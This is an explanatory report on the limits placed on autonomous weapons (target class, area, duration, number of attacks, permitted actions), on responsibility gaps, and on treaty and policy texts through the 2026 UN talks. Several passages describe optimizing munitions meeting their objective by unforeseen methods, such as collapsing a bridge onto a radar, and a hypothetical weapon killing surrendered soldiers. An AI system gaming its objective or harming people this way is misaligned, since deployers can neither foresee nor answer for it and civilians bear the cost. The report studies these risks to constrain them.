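# Limiting Where, When and What Autonomous Weapons May Attack: Effects on Surprise, Responsibility and Military Value

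## What is an operating envelope, and what is it meant to prevent?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use simple ones, such as mines and the rapid-firing guns that defend ships against missiles. An operating envelope is the full set of limits within which such a weapon may act on its own: what it may attack, where, for how long, how many times, by which actions and in what situations. The deployer is the person, typically a military commander, who sets or accepts these limits and decides to activate the weapon.

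These limits help keep existing weapons away from civilians. They have a further use with weapons whose software searches for a way to meet an objective instead of following a rule someone wrote. The search can lead to an attack that nobody considered, and if the attack goes badly, the deployer can say, perhaps truthfully, that they never intended it. Supporters of tight envelopes hope to prevent both the unforeseen attack and this excuse by limiting the weapon to actions its deployer has thought through.

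### From activation to strike

Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no human input to select and attack a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, describes what happens next in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure properties such as heat, movement, shape, sound or electromagnetic signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a generalized pattern such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle, and attacks if they match. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, since a mine that explodes under enough weight works on the same principle.

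The human, then, supplies a description of the targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, uses this to distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular flotilla of warships. A class of target, such as a model of tank, is not specific enough. The deployer of an autonomous weapon picks a class, an area and a period, and the weapon could attack anything there that fits the class during that period.

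In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to destroy one mobile air-defence radar and sends a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. The commander knows from intelligence only that the radar is somewhere within an area of 100 square kilometres. The radar moves by road, and its crew can switch it off. The area also contains other vehicles and other sources of radio signals. The munition carries the radar's target profile and needs no further instructions from the commander. It destroys itself in its first attack, so it can strike at most once. The radar is a military objective by nature, meaning that it is military in itself, like a tank or a warship, rather than because of its current use or location.

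*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, describes a real American design of much the same type. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System was a turbine-powered munition meant to search 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres) for missile-defence systems, air-defence systems or armoured vehicles. Its warhead had three configurations, and the machine was to choose among them.

When the commander activates the munition, nobody yet knows which object it will hit, or when or where in the area, because the environment triggers the strike. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls this a core problem with autonomous weapons. The ICRC insisted in the first edition of its paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), that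 a human still decides to launch and carry out the attack. But that person decides further ahead of the strike, and knows less about it, than a gunner who aims at something in view.

### Fixed rules and open-ended search

How much stays open depends on the mechanism that connects the sensors to the warhead. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that machines are commonly called automatic if they respond mechanically to their surroundings, automated if they follow more complex rules, and autonomous if they have some capacity to learn. It adds that many machines fall between these categories. For judging surprise, it is more useful to distinguish weapons with a fixed trigger rule from optimizing weapons.

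A munition might follow a fixed rule to dive on the source of a signal if the signal matches the profile and the source lies inside the area. The commander can read that rule and so knows what form the strike will take, but not which object will meet its conditions.

An optimizing weapon is an autonomous weapon that searches possible plans for the one that scores best on a mission objective. If the objective is the probability of putting the radar out of action, the best plan may be to dive on it immediately from above. It may also be to wait until the radar passes under a bridge and bring the bridge down on it, or to strike when an ammunition lorry has parked alongside. Nobody wrote these plans, and the commander may never have thought of them. Specification gaming is the usual name for a result like this when it meets the literal objective in a way the people who set it did not want.

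*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a very simple search of this type, in which a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on evolution, solves a maze. The algorithm starts with a population of random sequences of left and right turns, discards those that keep hitting walls, and recombines those that get further. The designer specifies the possible moves and the conditions for survival, and the search produces the route. Matthias also imagined a robot dog that adjusts its own gait to improve its performance. It starts to gallop because galloping reduces friction with the ground and so saves battery power, and it then runs into a small child, although no part of it has malfunctioned.

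Matthias worried mostly about machines that keep learning while in use. The ICRC shares this worry and warns that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful. But a weapon can optimize without learning. A planner whose software never changes after delivery will still produce plans for situations its programmers never imagined.

Armed forces have a reason to want such planners. Under mission command, the doctrine of many Western militaries, a commander states the intent and the constraints and lets subordinates choose the method. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a version of that relationship for machines. They object that the more familiar demand for "meaningful human control" assumes low-level autonomy and a human who micromanages. One weakness of the analogy is that a munition, unlike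 a lieutenant, cannot stand trial for choosing a criminal method.

### Surprise without malfunction

An unanticipated engagement is an attack whose target, place, time or method the deployer had not considered, whether or not the weapon malfunctioned. A mistaken attack is an attack on something that is not a lawful or intended target. An attack can be both, but often it is only one. If the munition dives on a civilian weather radar whose signal resembles the target profile, the attack is mistaken, but a careful commander may well have considered that possibility and judged the risk acceptably small. If the munition destroys the right radar by collapsing a bridge onto it, the method is unanticipated even though the target is correct and every component worked properly.

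Official terms don't fit this distinction well. A Department of Defense directive defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended or designed, and lists causes ranging from coding errors and jamming to "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The bridge attack might count as an unintended engagement because of the damage to the bridge and anyone on it. If the munition had used an equally unforeseen method that harmed only the radar, neither term would clearly apply.

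The difference matters because malfunctions are usually fixed by better engineering, which makes a weapon more reliable at carrying out whichever plan scores best but doesn't help the commander predict which plan that will be. Testing can reveal some odd plans in advance, but only in situations the testers thought to stage. Matthias went further and treated errors as unavoidable in machines that learn by trial and error. A "mistake" by such a machine is just part of its exploration of possible solutions, so a designer couldn't remove the mistakes without also removing the learning.

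### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should answer, though no person can fairly bear the blame. Matthias derived the idea from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control "in a suitable sense", which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, the owner is responsible if a properly used candle burns down the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

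Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour depends partly on what they learn from their surroundings after they leave the factory, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict it. Matthias argued that blaming either of them would be unjust and that giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to face a gap in responsibility.

Sparrow applied the argument to war with the example of an airborne weapon that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks who should stand trial. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and in any case they built a system whose choices they could not fully predict. The commanding officer's orders influenced the machine's action but did not determine it. The machine cannot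 be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear full responsibility. Sparrow holds that fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths, so using these weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

The natural reply is that whoever deploys a weapon is responsible for what it does. States taking part in United Nations talks endorsed a similar view in 2019, in guiding principles, quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, which state that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility in the military chain of command. *Warfare* (2026) argues that the human who chose to use the weapon is a better candidate for blame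 than the weapon itself. Sparrow had anticipated the reply and illustrated it with artillery shells, which sometimes land off target. The officer who gives the order to fire accepts that risk and is responsible for the people the shells kill. Philosophers still disagree about how far such replies succeed. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who think the gap cannot be resolved, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty.

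The artillery reply seems sound for a munition with a fixed trigger rule, because the commander knows the rule and roughly how it can go wrong, and accepts the risk.

The commander's responsibility for what a weapon attacks looks weaker when the weapon is an optimizing munition. An artillery officer does not know exactly where a shell will fall, but knows it may land short, long or wide and kill whoever is there, and can weigh that risk before firing. A commander who never considered that a munition might attack a bridge could not weigh that risk, and accepted the bridge's destruction only in the sense of accepting whatever might happen. In Matthias's terms, the manual does not cover this outcome. It may still be right to blame the commander for recklessly launching so open-ended a weapon, but that does not mean the commander chose to attack the bridge.

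*Warfare* concedes that the gap argument is strongest where machines act unpredictably. Delay adds to the difficulty because, according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), the time between authorizing an attack and its execution lets a commander disclaim knowledge of the system's specific actions. It is also hard to argue in law that the commander should have known, since a system working at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs.

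Sparrow would say that unpredictability is only part of the problem. Armies buy smart weapons because they expect them to hit the intended target more reliably than dumb ones, so the most autonomous weapons must differ from the rest by making choices. Narrowing what a weapon can do should help directly if the problem is a lack of foresight, as it is for Matthias, but if the problem is that a machine makes the choice, narrowing helps only by leaving less to choose. Sparrow, though, had in mind machines with something like desires and values of their own. A munition that merely searches for a high-scoring plan falls well short of that, so for such a weapon the argument from foresight is the main one.

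### The envelope as a repair

An operating envelope limits what an autonomous weapon can do so that a person can think through the possible outcomes beforehand, which offers an alternative to searching for a culprit afterwards. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike before activation, and that they can do so only under strict constraints that "limit the number of potential outcomes". It wants limits on the type of target, on the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation, and on the situations of use, together with effective human supervision. The idea predates the current concern with AI, as the ICRC (2016) had already noted that control over missile-defence weapons seemed to depend on operational constraints, such as confining the weapon to a single task. Binding international limits remain a proposal, since a UN arms conference in November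 2026 fell short of a treaty mandate amid American and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on its environment, and controls through human supervision and intervention. They write that such controls can reduce unpredictability "or at least compensate for" it. A rule that confines the munition to air-defence radars reduces unpredictability, because it removes some possible attacks and so brings the commander closer to knowing what the weapon will do. Keeping civilians out of the area is also worthwhile, but it only compensates for unpredictability, by reducing the harm done when the munition behaves unexpectedly.

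An envelope therefore has to pass two tests. The first is whether it reduces surprise, measured by how many of the attacks the weapon could still make within the limits are ones the deployer did not consider. Limits can reduce that number by ruling attacks out and by leaving a list short enough that the deployer actually goes through it. The second test is whether the envelope restores deployer ownership, meaning that the deployer is fairly answerable for an attack because it resulted from a choice the deployer understood and made.

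An envelope can prevent most surprises without giving the commander ownership of the strike. For example, a manufacturer might set limits so tight that the munition almost never does anything unexpected, then deliver it to a commander who has not read the limits and could not explain them. Written acceptance is not enough either, because a commander who writes "I accept full responsibility" before releasing a loosely limited optimizer takes on the blame without understanding any better what the munition will do. To own the strike fully, the commander would have to be able to recognize it as one of the attacks the order had allowed for, wherever in the 100 square kilometres it fell and however the munition carried it out.

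## What does each kind of limit rule out?

An attack can surprise the deployer by its target, place, time or method, and no single limit deals with all four. For example, a rule about targets doesn't restrict the method, and a weapon with a time limit can still attack the wrong thing before the deadline. The commander targeting the mobile radar therefore has to combine several limits.

### Target class

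A target-class limit restricts the kinds of object the weapon may attack. The commander in the example would allow only air-defence radars, which should rule out buses and radio masts. If the area holds two enemy radars, the limit does not determine which one the munition hits. It also leaves open where, when and how the munition attacks.

The commander thinks of a class, such as "air-defence radars", but the munition works from a target profile, and the two rarely match exactly. Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (2019), published by Article 36, a British organization that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, uses mines to illustrate this. An anti-personnel mine is meant to hit enemy soldiers, but it might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms, so animals, vehicles and civilians on foot also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms has a narrower profile,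 but an army lorry and a farmer's lorry both match it.

A narrower profile reduces such mistakes but misses more targets. If the munition accepts only one exact radar signal, a small change in how the crew operates the radar may hide it. A looser profile matches more radars, perhaps including the civilian weather radar. In either case, the commander needs to know what else matches the profile. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If its makers test it only on armoured vehicles, they may tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles, even though nobody has checked whether it also attacks delivery vans.

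### The case for military objectives by nature

The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, mainly because of the delay between activation and strike. Under the laws of war, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The commander has to judge this before activation, so the judgement is sound only if the object's status is likely to stay the same until the strike.

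Many objects may be military objectives only temporarily. The ICRC's example is a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective during this use and a civilian object again afterwards. A hotel that temporarily houses troops can change status in the same way, as can a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A tank, warship or military radar contributes to military action much more steadily, so a commander can classify it in advance with more confidence.

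The ICRC adds that such objects are easier to recognize. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed around the signature of a military submarine, but a weapon that looks for the utility trucks soldiers use may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Ease of recognition is separate from stable status. Even if a munition could recognize one particular requisitioned truck without fail, it would still be wrong to attack the truck an hour after the army had returned it to its owner.

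The ICRC (2026) objected when a draft text for the UN talks no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, saying that this change significantly weakened the proposed rules.

The argument from stable status works less well for the people inside the target. The ICRC counts armoured personnel carriers as military by nature, and a carrier remains a military vehicle while it takes wounded soldiers to the rear. But the wounded are out of the fight, and the law forbids attacks on them. The same goes for a tank crew who have opened the hatches and raised their hands. The ICRC argues for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly partly because a person's status can change within seconds, yet tanks usually have people in them. The ICRC (2021) partly acknowledged this difficulty in its position paper on autonomous weapons, which quoted a remark by Boulanin and colleagues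 that the ethical concerns about targeting humans could also arise with inhabited military vehicles, aircraft and buildings.

These cases weaken the argument but don't overturn it. The ICRC claims only that military objectives by nature carry a lower risk than other targets. That seems right, since requisitioned trucks presumably return to civilian use far more often than tank crews surrender beneath a circling munition. Still, a commander can't assume that a strike will be lawful just because the target is in the right class. The argument is strongest for incoming missiles, which carry nobody. It is less clear for the radar. If the crew switch it off and come out with a white flag, a munition that homes in on radar signals loses its target, but one that recognizes the vehicle by its shape still attacks it.

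### Area and duration

An area limit confines strikes to a stretch of ground, sea or air. It rules out distant targets and gives the commander a definite place to study. In the example, the commander can mark the villages, the weather radar and every bridge on a map of the 100 square kilometres, but the limit does not determine where in that area the strike will fall. Article 36 notes that the area that matters is where the weapon may search and attack, which can be much smaller than its flying range. The munition might cross 50 kilometres of countryside with its seeker off and start searching only when it reaches that area.

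Planners can also exclude places within the area where the weapon may attack. Boulanin and colleagues describe no-strike lists, on which planners mark protected buildings such as schools and hospitals, or places where civilians are likely to be. Fragments from a strike outside an excluded place can still reach it, so a careful commander would leave a margin around each one.

A time limit guards against changes in the area after the munition is activated. The commander's picture of the area is accurate, at best, at activation. After that, traffic moves, a market opens or soldiers surrender. Switching the munition off after 20 minutes rules out strikes in circumstances that develop later, though the commander still doesn't know when in those 20 minutes it will strike. The time limit also rules out some of an optimizing munition's longer plans, such as waiting for the radar to reach a bridge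 an hour's drive away.

When a search starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A 20-minute search that begins two days after the last reconnaissance flight may take place in an area that has changed completely. Article 36 therefore wants the commander to make the legal judgement shortly before the search, and doesn't regard a short search as enough. The weapon also needs a way to stop when time is up. It can destroy itself, switch itself off or be recalled, though a recall depends on a radio link that the enemy may jam.

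### Number of attacks and permitted actions

A cap on the number of attacks limits how often a weapon can repeat a mistake, but it does not make any one attack more likely to hit the right target. Suppose a munition that can strike only once homes in on engine heat in an area that contains one enemy armoured vehicle and nine civilian cars, and is equally likely to find any of them first. The cap limits the loss to one vehicle, but there is a 90% chance that the vehicle is a civilian car.

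The cap should also apply to the whole operation, because fifty single-use munitions with identical software may all make the same mistake about the same kind of vehicle, even though each stays within its own limit of one attack. The power of each strike also matters. Article 36 contrasts a warhead that throws blast and fragments over a wide area with one that fires a single projectile. Knowing what surrounds the target is more important with the wide-area warhead, but it is hard when the target's position is unknown.

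Limits on actions restrict how a munition may attack. A munition with a fixed trigger rule hardly needs them, since all it can do is dive on the target. For an optimizing munition, they are the only direct protection against the plan to collapse a bridge onto the radar. "Destroy only air-defence radars" arguably permits that plan, because the radar is still what the munition sets out to destroy, whereas "Strike nothing except an air-defence radar" forbids it. Under either wording, the munition could still wait until an ammunition lorry has parked beside the radar and then strike the radar itself. To prevent that, the commander could order it to attack at the first opportunity, or to hold fire while other vehicles are close. Each rule rules out one plan, and a munition that is good at planning may find others.

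An action limit can be a setting that the user changes between missions. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) discusses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that recognizes targets by machine learning. In standard use, the operator assigns it a particular target before release. Its manufacturer, Rafael, has mentioned automatic switching to a second target as a possible upgrade, and lets the user set the policy on whether the weapon may attack something else when it can't find the assigned target. That policy could therefore determine whether the munition is semi-autonomous or autonomous.

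### Situations of use

The most important limit on situations is that civilians must be absent. A commander can choose an empty place, such as a stretch of open sea, or try to empty one with fences, warnings or a declared exclusion zone. The absence of civilians reduces harm, but it reduces surprise only if civilian objects are absent too. In the example, evacuating the farmers would not remove the weather radar or the bridges.

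Civilians can also enter a cleared area while the weapon is still active. Article 36 notes that landmines have stayed active after their fences fell into disrepair or the soldiers guarding them fled. It also warns that clearing an area shifts part of the burden onto civilians, who have to stay away. Boulanin and colleagues expect such measures to be difficult in populated places, and they insist that a commander who has cleared an area must still judge whether the attack is lawful.

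The weapon could instead detect civilians itself. Sari considers programming it to break off an attack whenever it detects a risk of civilian harm. It would then not have to weigh that harm against the military advantage, which Sari thinks current AI does not do well enough. But this rule would severely reduce the weapon's usefulness, and avoiding every risk to civilian objects would be harder than avoiding risks to people.

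Article 36 has a deeper objection, based on the legal rule that soldiers must assume an object is civilian unless they have evidence that it isn't. If a weapon holds fire only when it recognizes an ambulance, a civilian vehicle that matches the target profile is safe only if it displays the right markings and the weapon can detect them. Commanders might also come to rely on the safeguard and send weapons into places they would otherwise have avoided. Article 36 is less concerned about a ship's gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the surroundings are fairly well controlled and protected objects can appear in only a few ways.

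### Measurement and recognition

Some limits need only a measurement. A clock can enforce a time limit whatever the sensors detect, a counter can enforce a cap on attacks, and a position fix can keep the weapon inside its area. Measurements can fail, and an enemy can falsify a position fix by transmitting fake satellite-navigation signals, but engineers know what a correct reading would be and can test for it. A target-class limit requires the weapon to classify what its sensors detect, so the limit can be no more reliable than the classifier.

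The rule "Do not attack schools" depends on recognition if the weapon has to identify a school from the air. If planners enter the school's coordinates beforehand, the weapon only has to track its own position. This second method works only for things that planners know about and that don't move, which excludes ambulances and most of the people a commander would want to spare.

A weapon can recognize its targets more or less directly. Sari compares the SPICE-250 with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts for radars and closely resembles the one in the example. The Harpy checks the signals it detects against a library of signals from hostile air-defence systems. Its permitted targets are hostile radars that are transmitting, so it recognizes them by the feature that defines the class. The SPICE-250 matches what its camera sees against visual features it has learned. Those features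 are proxies for the ones that matter legally, so the limit holds only to the extent that objects with the learned features also have the legally relevant ones.

Learned features can also fail in ways that a commander would find hard to foresee. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, explains in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that image-recognition software does not understand what it classifies and so can make mistakes that no human would. Article 36 adds that the objects it confuses with targets may not look anything like them to a person. A commander who knows that a munition confuses air-defence radars with weather radars can look for weather radars on the map. If the munition might also mistake some arrangement of farm machinery for an air-defence radar, though no person would, the commander would not know to look for it.

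Clocks and counters are more dependable but cruder, because they stop correct attacks as well as mistaken ones. They give a poor classifier fewer chances to make mistakes but can't make it more accurate.

### How limits make up for one another

Boulanin and colleagues worked through fictional but realistic missions on land, at sea and in the air with a group of experts. They concluded that no single combination of controls suits every case, and that where one control is weak, others have to compensate. Weapons already in service combine limits in very different ways.

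Apart from landmines, autonomous targeting began mainly at sea and in the air, where the surroundings are generally simpler, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2021). The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended American warships since 1980, can search, track, fire and check the result without an operator's input. It may have to fire repeatedly, and too fast for anyone to approve each engagement, so its other limits are tight. The gun attacks missiles and aircraft close to its ship, usually with few civilians nearby, and a sailor can stop it.

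Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles by shooting down rockets and missiles just before they hit. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) lists the Arena system for the T-80 tank as an example. Tanks often operate near people, so these systems depend more heavily on a narrow target class and a very small defended area. Fragments may still injure anyone standing beside the vehicle.

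Sensor-fused munitions can attack a broader class of targets. They scan the ground as they fall, in some designs for the heat and shape of a vehicle, which a civilian lorry might match. The risk is tolerable only because each munition searches a small patch of ground for a few seconds and fires once, in a place where the gunners expect armoured vehicles and no civilian traffic. It would be reckless to give the same target profile to a munition that circled for hours over a main road.

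Sari cites a search time of two and a half hours for the Harpy, and its users can launch it without knowing where any radar is. Its area and time limits are therefore loose, and it relies instead on a narrow, directly recognizable target class and a single warhead. Its actions are also limited, since it abandons the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. An old anti-personnel mine has loose limits of almost every kind. Any passer-by matches its target profile, and it has no time limit.

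Limits can replace one another only when they guard against the same thing. Emptying the area and shortening the search both reduce the number of wrong objects the munition might come across, so either can make up for a loose target profile. Neither makes up for a missing limit on the method, because even in a valley with no civilians, an optimizing munition could bring a bridge down on the radar within a minute of activation.

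## Which limits do law and military policy already set?

States began writing limits of this kind into treaties more than a century ago, to control mines. The older treaties set exact figures for narrow classes of weapon. The newer texts on autonomous weapons cover everything from a ship's gun to a loitering munition, and mostly leave the figures to the people who use them.

### Figures in the older treaties

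In 1907, states meeting in The Hague adopted a convention on naval contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It forbids laying an unanchored mine unless the mine becomes harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it ceases to control it. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. The hour starts when control ends, not when the mine is laid, because the convention aimed to protect peaceful shipping from mines that nobody controlled any longer. The convention also bans laying contact mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", but a navy can evade that rule by claiming another purpose.

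Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limits how long some anti-personnel land mines may remain active. The limits apply to mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to others that soldiers lay outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up, such as a battery that runs flat, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days. Of 5,000 such mines, up to 500 may remain after 30 days, and up to five may still work after 120 days.

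The protocol therefore allows time limits to fail, but only up to a set rate. The American directive and the December 2025 Geneva draft, both discussed below, set no maximum failure rate. The protocol itself is less strict about scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

Most states soon decided that these limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines, because even a short-lived mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. As the ICRC recounts, they banned anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997 and left anti-vehicle mines legal.

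The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans weapons that scatter small bombs over an area, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts munitions that meet five conditions. The munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each of these must weigh more than four kilograms. Each must also be designed to "detect and engage a single target object", and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Some sensor-fused munitions meet these conditions. The treaty treats a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard, because the alternative is to scatter submunitions that can't detect targets. But the article doesn't specify what kind of object the target must be, so a submunition designed to find any vehicle could qualify.

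The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the 1997 ban nor the cluster munitions treaty, though all three accept Amended Protocol II.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The original version limited only time, requiring a weapon to complete its engagements in a timeframe "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else break off or request input from a human operator before continuing. The 2023 version added geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and kept the choice between stopping and requesting input. If the radar-hunting munition finds no target within its 20 minutes, it may therefore request more time, but it has to stop if the enemy is jamming its radio.

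The directive sets no maximum for any of these limits. A commander can order a twelve-hour search of a whole province, and the weapon complies as long as it stays within that area and time. In the 2012 version, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons met these requirements, whereas in the 2023 version they have to provide "sufficient confidence". The more cautious wording is probably more honest, since no test programme covers every situation.

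Pressure for tighter envelopes comes mainly from the approval process. An autonomous weapon can go through ordinary procurement if an operator supervises it, it attacks only objects, and it defends a base, ship or vehicle against incoming attacks. Most other autonomous weapons that use lethal force need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. An American version of the radar-hunting munition would need these approvals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and Congress must be notified of any waiver. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the primer, although it is commonly misread as doing so. It requires "appropriate" levels of human judgement, which can differ from one weapon or battlefield to another.

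In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, until 3 September (90 days) to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026. It may have issued one on time and notified the defence committees in Congress, as the law requires within 30 days of any change, without publishing it.

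The order doesn't make clear whether the limits will loosen. It criticizes the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which may put the double review at risk. It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Military AI could meet these requirements with or without the 2023 wording on time and area. The order also bars any arrangement that would let a company block or disable an AI system on which the forces depend, so a supplier would find it hard to enforce its own limits by keeping the power to switch the weapon off.

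US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about the directive that month. He asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries would manipulate weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also asked what protections civilians had in countries that host American forces.

### The Geneva draft and the ICRC's proposal

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted elements of a possible instrument. The group's mandate was to do this "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

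The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December, deals with limits mainly in two paragraphs of its third part. Paragraph 2 prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Paragraph 7 lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
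- Users can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, even through learning during use.
- Users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself, or both.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

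Paragraph 7 says only that states "should" limit duration, so a state could ignore that advice without breaking the paragraph. But paragraph 2 prohibits a state from using a weapon whose effects its commanders could not anticipate, even if it has taken every listed measure. How restrictive this prohibition is depends largely on how much a commander has to foresee.

The ICRC wants binding and stricter rules. The table compares its proposal with the December draft and the American directive.

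| Limit | Department of Defense, 2023 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | No fixed class | Restricted types of target; "military objects" only | Military objectives by nature only; never people |
| Area and duration | As the commander intends | Restrictions on both; a defined perimeter | Limits on both |
| Number of attacks | Not listed | Restricted | Limited |
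| Permitted actions | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Civilians nearby | No specific limit | Measures to make harm less likely | No civilians or civilian objects present |
| If something goes wrong | Stop or ask the operator | Deactivation, self-destruction or both | Supervision and deactivation where feasible, otherwise self-destruction or neutralization |
| Legal force | Policy for American forces | Mostly advice | Proposed treaty law |

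Whether the commander in the example could launch would depend on which of these rules applied. Under the ICRC's rule, the munition could not search the 100 square kilometres, because the area contains villages, bridges and a civilian weather radar. Under the December draft, it probably could if the commander limited the search tightly enough to anticipate its effects. Under the directive, it could search the whole area if the weapon had passed senior review and the commander followed the laws of war.

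None of the three lists the actions a weapon may take, so none directly forbids an optimizing munition from collapsing a bridge onto the radar. A commander could treat a ban on such methods as an "operational constraint" under the directive, but the directive doesn't require one. The December draft and the ICRC deal with unexpected methods through general rules against unpredictable weapons. Those rules may well cover the bridge attack, but someone must first recognize that the munition's planning is unpredictable, and it may look predictable if the munition has always dived on its target in tests.

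The phrase "military objects" is also ambiguous. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats it as a restriction to military objectives by nature, which would exclude a hotel full of troops. A state that wanted more freedom could argue that the hotel is a military object for as long as the troops stay there.

### How the draft changed in 2026

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another version of the rolling text dated 5 June 2026, followed by a draft report on 7 July. The July draft still prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), it also still listed restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. But the paragraph on human control had four sub-paragraphs, down from five in the December version, and the restriction to military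 targets was removed.

The ICRC asked states to restore that restriction in the ICRC's own, stricter wording. It also asked them to ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Even without these additions, the ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

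Ambassador In den Bosch made further cuts in the group's last week. According to an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), one was a paragraph that some delegations could not accept because "shall" sounded like treaty language. Replacing "shall" with "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria regretted the cut and described the paragraph as covering manufacturing and related issues. The December draft had a paragraph of this kind, under which states were not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

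On 4 September, Ambassador In den Bosch put on record how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, a weapon that chooses its targets within a class still counts as autonomous, as it does under the American directive. A manufacturer therefore could not escape the rules just by giving its munition a very narrow target class.

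The group adopted its report by consensus later that day. In den Bosch told a meeting the following week that the report still specified how humans should exercise control and judgement, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

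### Supporters and opponents of binding limits

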